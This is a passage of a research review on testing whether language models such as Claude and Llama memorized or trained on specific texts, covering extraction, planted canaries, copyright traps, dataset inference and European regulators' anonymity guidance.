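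Liu and colleagues deleted those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. They then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, and about 1% of the completions remained.

Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of the remaining sequences and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data. The sequences that remained under the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues report finding no cases of "creative generalization".

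They also showed that someone could produce such completions on purpose. They chose recent texts, including a blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each by replacing tokens at random or changing the case of letters. No damaged copy contained a long run of the original tokens. After fine-tuning on these copies, some models could complete the original word for word. When about half the tokens were random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded.

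Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen, so producing a text doesn't prove the model memorized it. They instead measure memorization by how much further the model can compress a text than a reference model can. This separates memorization from general ability more cleanly, but it needs exact probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on Claude.

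Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training text should count as a member. If a model can still complete a famous passage after someone deletes one exact copy from the training data, it has probably memorized the passage from other copies. They also say a proper test would include matched non-members. If a model can continue Roman numerals it has never seen, the matched non-members will score high too. This will raise the threshold, so the test won't count the continuation as evidence of membership.

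The reply is convincing for most purposes, and the results from Liu and colleagues support it. Cooper and colleagues overstate one detail when they say the experiment failed to remove near-duplicates, since the five-token filter removed many of them. But with that filter the completions almost disappeared, as one would expect if the near-duplicates were their source. The experiment also asked the model for only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated part of the experiment with OLMo 2 1B and found that many of the texts the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different copies.

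The objection still matters when the source of the text is in dispute. If Claude outputs the doctor's paragraph, it matters little to the patient whether Anthropic collected it from her website or from a forum that copied it. An author who has to prove that a developer used a particular pirated file needs more evidence, because the model may have learned the same words from quotations elsewhere. A tester comparing two models should decide in advance whether near-duplicates count and apply the same rule to both.

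### Failed attempts and commercial systems

Extraction can show that a model memorized a text, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out memorization. Lemley and Cooper make this point in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). Cooper co-wrote several of the works that defend extraction as evidence, so the paper's agreement with them counts for less than an independent group's would, but the argument doesn't depend on authority. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a passage on each attempt, there is about a 90% chance that the passage never appears in 100,000 attempts. Yet for 50 tokens of ordinary prose, a one-in-a-million probability may be far higher than any unseen text would reach.

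Failure can also depend on the prompt. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models output more of their training data when the prompt contains more of the preceding text. A tester who gives Claude one sentence and Llama a whole page could extract more from Llama for that reason alone. Extraction also rose with the model's size and with the number of copies of a text in the training data. A paragraph posted once on a small website is therefore much harder to extract than a bestseller, so results for *The Da Vinci Code* are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce that paragraph.

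The amount of information a model can store is also limited. Morris and colleagues estimate from experiments on small models that a GPT-style model can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. If this holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes of information about its training data. Meta trained a model of that size on about 7 terabytes. Most training texts would therefore leave too little trace for anyone to extract them, even though they are members of the training set.

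Commercial systems add refusals and output filters. If Claude declines to continue a novel, the tester learns only that this request failed that day, not whether the weights contain the next page. A filter that blocks long quotations reduces leakage through the service but not from the weights, so it doesn't protect someone whose text is in a stolen copy of the model.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering between 4.0% and 95.8% of one novel from four commercial systems. The researchers used different settings for each system and declined to rank the systems by risk. The 95.8% figure is strong evidence that at least one commercial model had memorized almost the whole book. Another procedure might have recovered more from the system with the 4.0% result, so that figure is only a lower bound.

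If Claude outputs 40 distinctive words from the doctor's paragraph that were not in the researcher's prompt, and never does the same for similar new case reports, she has good evidence that it trained on the paragraph or a close copy. If Llama outputs such a passage but Claude doesn't, she can report that her procedure failed to extract the paragraph from Claude's service within her budget, but she can't conclude that Anthropic left it out of Claude's training data.

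## Planted data and audits with the developer's help

Suppose the doctor is about to post a second paragraph and wants to be able to prove later whether a model trained on it. She has a computer generate 1,000 random strings of eight characters. She draws one at random and hides it in the page's code, where web crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. She never publishes the other 999.

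When a new model comes out, the researcher measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and sorts them from lowest to highest. Say the published string comes fourth. If the model never trained on the page, the doctor could just as easily have drawn any of the other strings, so the published string had a 4/1,000 chance of landing in the top four, which gives a p-value of 0.004. If the researcher had decided beforehand to count any place in the top ten as a detection, the false positive rate would be 1%.

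This is the canary test that Zhang and colleagues accept as proof. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the randomness comes from the doctor's draw. Some strings may be easier for the model than others, such as those that start with a digit, but this can't have influenced which string she drew. The draw guarantees that the string she drew and the others are exchangeable, whereas the conformal test for extraction has to assume this about the suspected text and the controls.

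The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it elsewhere. The doctor should also deposit the list and her choice with a third party before the model comes out. Otherwise the developer could accuse her of picking the string after seeing the losses.

### The same test on Llama and Claude

Like the conformal test, this one is valid at any level of access. Claude's API returns no losses, but the researcher can send Claude the text that comes before the string, collect many continuations and rank the 1,000 candidate strings by how often each appears. If she counts ties against herself, the p-value is still correct. But if none of the candidates appears, they all tie and the p-value is 1.

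Suppose each of the eight characters could be any of 100, so a model that has never seen the string gives it a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose also that training on the page raises this to 10⁻⁸. A researcher with exact probabilities would see the string rank far above the other possible strings. A researcher with text-only access would need about 100 million requests to see it once, which would cost roughly $100,000 at the rate Niu and colleagues paid for Claude Haiku 4.5. Detecting the string on Llama but not on Claude would therefore be little evidence of which model had memorized more.

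### How often a planted text has to appear

Even someone with exact probabilities probably can't detect one hidden string on one page. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added the same random string to many documents and compared the model's loss on it with the losses on other random strings. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, the loss on the added string fell as they marked more documents, but marking more than 200 made little further difference. Longer strings were easier to detect because their average loss varies less between random strings, so the same drop stands out more. The signal was weaker with more training data and stronger in larger models.

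Wei and colleagues also found a natural version of the experiment in BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. Programmers often post hashes, which are random-looking strings computed from files. The researchers compared BLOOM's loss on hashes from its training data with that on random strings of the same format. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than 90 times. One 128-character hash stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences, while two others with many occurrences gave weak results because most of the repeats were in a single document.

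In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use hashes, shortened web links and similar strings to audit models that are already trained. The auditor finds such strings in a suspected dataset and generates new ones by the same rule to serve as non-members. On Pythia and OLMo, the method correctly identified training data from a range of sources with no false positives. It suits code repositories better than medical case reports, which seldom contain hashes. A hash can also appear on several websites, so detecting it doesn't always show which site the developer copied.

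In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested planted text in CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on far more data (3 trillion tokens). Before training, they inserted machine-written passages into 6,000 public-domain books. The non-members were passages that they produced with the same generator but did not insert. The table shows the AUC of an attack that divides CroissantLLM's loss by Llama 2 7B's.

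| Copies of the passage in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

With 500 passages of each kind, an AUC below about 0.54 is compatible with guessing. Even 1,000 copies of the longest passage gave only a moderate score, whereas about 90 occurrences were enough in BLOOM. BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and was trained on roughly a ninth as much text, so an author can't assume that the number of copies needed for one model will work on another. A news site could hide a passage in thousands of articles, but a novelist would find it hard to repeat a passage 1,000 times. A developer who deletes repeated passages would also remove the trap, although Meeus and colleagues argue that most developers look only for repeated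 documents.

### Ordinary texts inserted at random

Random strings and machine-written passages differ from the texts that people usually worry about. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted ordinary book passages, short biographies and exam questions into the training data of new open-data models. They chose at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. These are the AUCs of the plain loss attack on the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens:

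| Copies | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This attack can barely detect a text that appears once, but it almost always detects one that appears 64 times. Random assignment rules out the date and style differences that bias WikiMIA.

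Memorization also depends on the amount of training data and on when a text appears in training. Models memorized the same insertions less well when they trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. In a separate set of models with 1 billion parameters, texts inserted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memorization at the end, while texts inserted only in the last quarter left more than texts spread throughout. If Meta used a medical website early in training and Anthropic used it late, Claude could leak more about it than Meta's model, even if both companies used it equally often.

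Extraction also needed more copies than detection did. On the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies clearly changed the loss on Wikipedia passages, but a test of verbatim completion showed a difference only with 16 or more. A tester limited to text could therefore miss passages that someone with the weights would find.

Hubble could be used to measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker sees only generated text. A tester could run SimMIA or WPMIA on the texts inserted into the training data, then run attacks that use exact probabilities on the same texts. Hubble also includes twin models trained without the insertions, which make good reference models. The results would still describe models much smaller than Claude, but the measured difference between text-only access and access to probabilities would not depend on dates or guessed membership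 labels.

### How the choice of canary changes the ranking

A developer can plant canaries that outsiders can't. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned ten small open-weight models on conversations with canaries mixed in. Each canary was an ordinary text followed by one secret token. They tried several kinds of secret, including a random token, a token that never followed the previous one in the training data, and a new token added to the model's vocabulary. They then used the plain loss attack. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 1% for three of the models.

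| Model | Random token | Unlikely pair of tokens | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 40.6% | 50.8% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

Llama appears to leak about ten times as much as Qwen with random tokens, but Qwen appears to leak more with new tokens. A comparison of two models can therefore reverse even when the tester has full access to the probabilities and knows every label.

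The training method also affects the result. In this test, the models learned to predict only the secret. When Panda and colleagues trained them to predict every token, as developers do in pretraining, Llama's rate for random tokens fell from 44.2% to 1.6%. A high score on fine-tuning canaries is therefore poor evidence about pretraining text.

Panda and colleagues argue that developers who test only random canaries may underestimate leakage, because researchers who extract real data look for whatever the model memorized best. The results mostly support this argument, although the new token did worse than the random one on Llama. Unusual canaries estimate the worst case, so they don't show how likely Claude is to reveal an ordinary case report.

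Meeus and colleagues found in *The Canary's Echo* that very improbable canaries work poorly when the attacker sees only generated text. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) look for a compromise in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They use a model at a high temperature to write texts like the private data, which makes the wording unusual but usually still readable. At Google, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries included in training and another 3,000 held back.

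They measure how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of each canary:

s(c) = log p(c | fine-tuned model) − log p(c | original model)

Mitchell and colleagues then check whether the inserted canaries score higher than the others. To audit text generated by the fine-tuned model, they train a second model on that text and compute the same kind of score on it. The second model can pick up faint changes spread across thousands of generated emails, even if no email repeats a canary. They can therefore compare how much leaks when a model is released with how much leaks when only its text is released, using the same canaries and nearly the same attack. A company that keeps its model closed could run this audit before publishing generated data. The audit doesn't directly test a chatbot, because a chatbot's users choose their own prompts.

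If the developer trained with differential privacy, the results of a canary audit can also be compared with a mathematical upper bound. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a guarantee that ε was at most 4. Their audits with new-token canaries established lower bounds on ε averaging 0.97 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.09 for random canaries. The true ε for this training is probably between about 1 and 4. A low bound from a small audit is weak evidence of privacy, because the number of guesses limits how high the bound can be. Even if all 100 of the auditor's guesses had been right, the audit could have certified a lower bound of only 2.99 at 99% confidence.

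### Pooling one author's texts

Most authors never planted data in their texts, but they can still use *dataset inference*, which combines weak evidence from many texts. The method in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) runs several membership attacks on each of an author's published texts and on a set of unpublished ones, combines the scores, and tests whether the two groups differ.

Suppose published texts score only 0.1 standard deviations higher on average than unpublished ones because the model trained on them. The AUC for a single text is then about 0.53, which is useless for judging any one text. With n texts in each group, the difference in averages has a z-score of

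z = 0.1 × √(n/2)

With 100 texts in each group, z is 0.7, which could easily arise by chance. With 2,000, z is 3.2, and a value that high would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

But pooling magnifies a difference in style as much as leakage. If the doctor polishes the case reports she publishes and leaves the others as rough notes, the published ones might score 0.1 standard deviations higher on a model that never saw any of them. Adding more texts would then make a false finding of leakage look more certain. The method therefore requires unpublished texts that come from the same distribution as the published ones and have never leaked. Drafts rarely qualify, and other people may have quoted or discussed the published versions.

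An author could meet the first condition by writing 4,000 comparable texts and choosing at random which half to publish, but few would want to hold back half their work. Software can generate substitutes for the unpublished texts, but Rossi and colleagues point out that this takes extensive training and leaves some difference between the real and synthetic texts. On a closed model, the author also needs a way to compute the scores. *LLM Dataset Inference* assumes that the author or a trusted third party, such as law enforcement, runs the test. A court could in principle order a developer to provide the probabilities.

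### Fine-tuning as a test of a closed model

A tester who can fine-tune a closed model through its API can collect records the model is unlikely to have seen, remove near-duplicates, fine-tune the model on a random half and then attack it. Repeating this with an open-weight model, using the same records and number of passes, gives a comparison in which the labels for both models correctly show which records were used for fine-tuning.

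Such a result can depend heavily on the records and the questions, as it did for the quiz attack by Chen and colleagues. On the fine-tuned GPT-4o, the attack's AUC was 0.985 for fiction and 0.904 for film and television data. It scored 0.880 on questions about text and 0.755 on questions about numbers. Rewriting the questions in a more complicated style lowered the AUC on a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B from 0.820 to 0.720. A tester comparing two models therefore has to use the same records and the same questions for both.

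A hospital can use this design to test whether a fine-tuned commercial model would expose its patients' records, but the design doesn't show whether OpenAI used the doctor's paragraph in pretraining.

### Developers' own memorization figures

Developers can run much better tests than outsiders because they have access to their training data, but they don't all measure the same thing. According to Panda and colleagues, Google tested PaLM 2 and Gemini with many thousands of canaries. Each canary had 50 random tokens as a prompt and another 50 as the secret. Google's researchers concluded that the models memorized little.

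For its open-weight Gemma 3 models, Google instead sampled real training texts. It gave the model 50 tokens from a text and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly or with small changes. Meta also tested whether Llama 3 would complete training passages verbatim, but it chose passages by how often they occurred in the training data and varied their length, language and subject.

The resulting percentages can't be used to rank the companies' models. A random string is harder to memorize than a popular quotation, and a sample with many repeated passages will give a higher rate than one drawn evenly from the whole dataset. Counting completions with small changes as matches also raises the rate. Completion rates also need a baseline from matched texts that weren't in the training data. To compare Gemini with Llama, Google and Meta would have to agree on how to select the texts, how much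 of each to show the model, how many copies to allow and what counts as a match.

### What a developer or auditor could test

Anthropic's staff don't need an attack to check whether the company trained on the doctor's paragraph, because they can search the training data. An attack is still useful for measuring how much someone without that data could learn.

The best test would start before training. Suppose an independent auditor gives Anthropic 20,000 new case reports, after removing near-duplicates, and a computer randomly picks half for training. Once the model is finished, the auditor attacks it in three ways at an FPR of 1%, with these invented results:

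| What the auditor can use | Share of members identified |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities and an earlier checkpoint as the reference | 30% |
| Text from the model without output filters | 6% |
| Text from the public service | 2% |

The drop from 30% to 6% comes from losing the probabilities and the reference model. If the prompts and settings stay the same, the drop from 6% to 2% comes from the filters and whatever else Anthropic adds to the service. Someone who stole the weights could still identify 30%. If Meta ran the same test on Llama, with the same kinds of reports and the same number of copies, readers could compare both the weights and the services.

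Planted texts can take up very little of the training data. The insertions in Hubble made up 0.016% of its 500-billion-token training set, and Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability. Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting canaries into the training data of the model the company will release, because a separate test model may memorize different things. An auditor should choose the canaries and keep the random assignment secret from whoever runs the attack.

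After training a model, a developer can still supply any random held-out split it made before training, correct the labels in datasets such as WikiMIA-25, and tell the auditor how many copies of each text it used. An auditor could then compute exact probabilities on Claude without the developer publishing the model's weights or training data. The results would still be only a lower bound on leakage.

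### What European regulators ask

European data protection law doesn't apply to information that is truly anonymous, so developers have a reason to argue that their models contain no personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, explained when regulators should accept that argument. The chance of extracting personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators should consider every means of obtaining the data that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

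The first condition concerns leakage from the weights and the second leakage through the service, so a test of Claude's public API can support only part of a claim that the model is anonymous. The Board also says regulators may reach different conclusions about a publicly available model and one that only a company's employees can use.

The Board lists evidence for regulators to consider, including tests of a model's resistance to membership inference, extraction, the reproduction of training data and attacks that reconstruct it. In 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published further guidance on how developers should analyse and document whether a model is anonymous. The Board's opinion sets no standard attack, false positive rate or number of queries. A developer could therefore report a low score from an attack too weak to find anything, so a regulator should ask whether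 the same attack detects canaries the developer is known to have planted.
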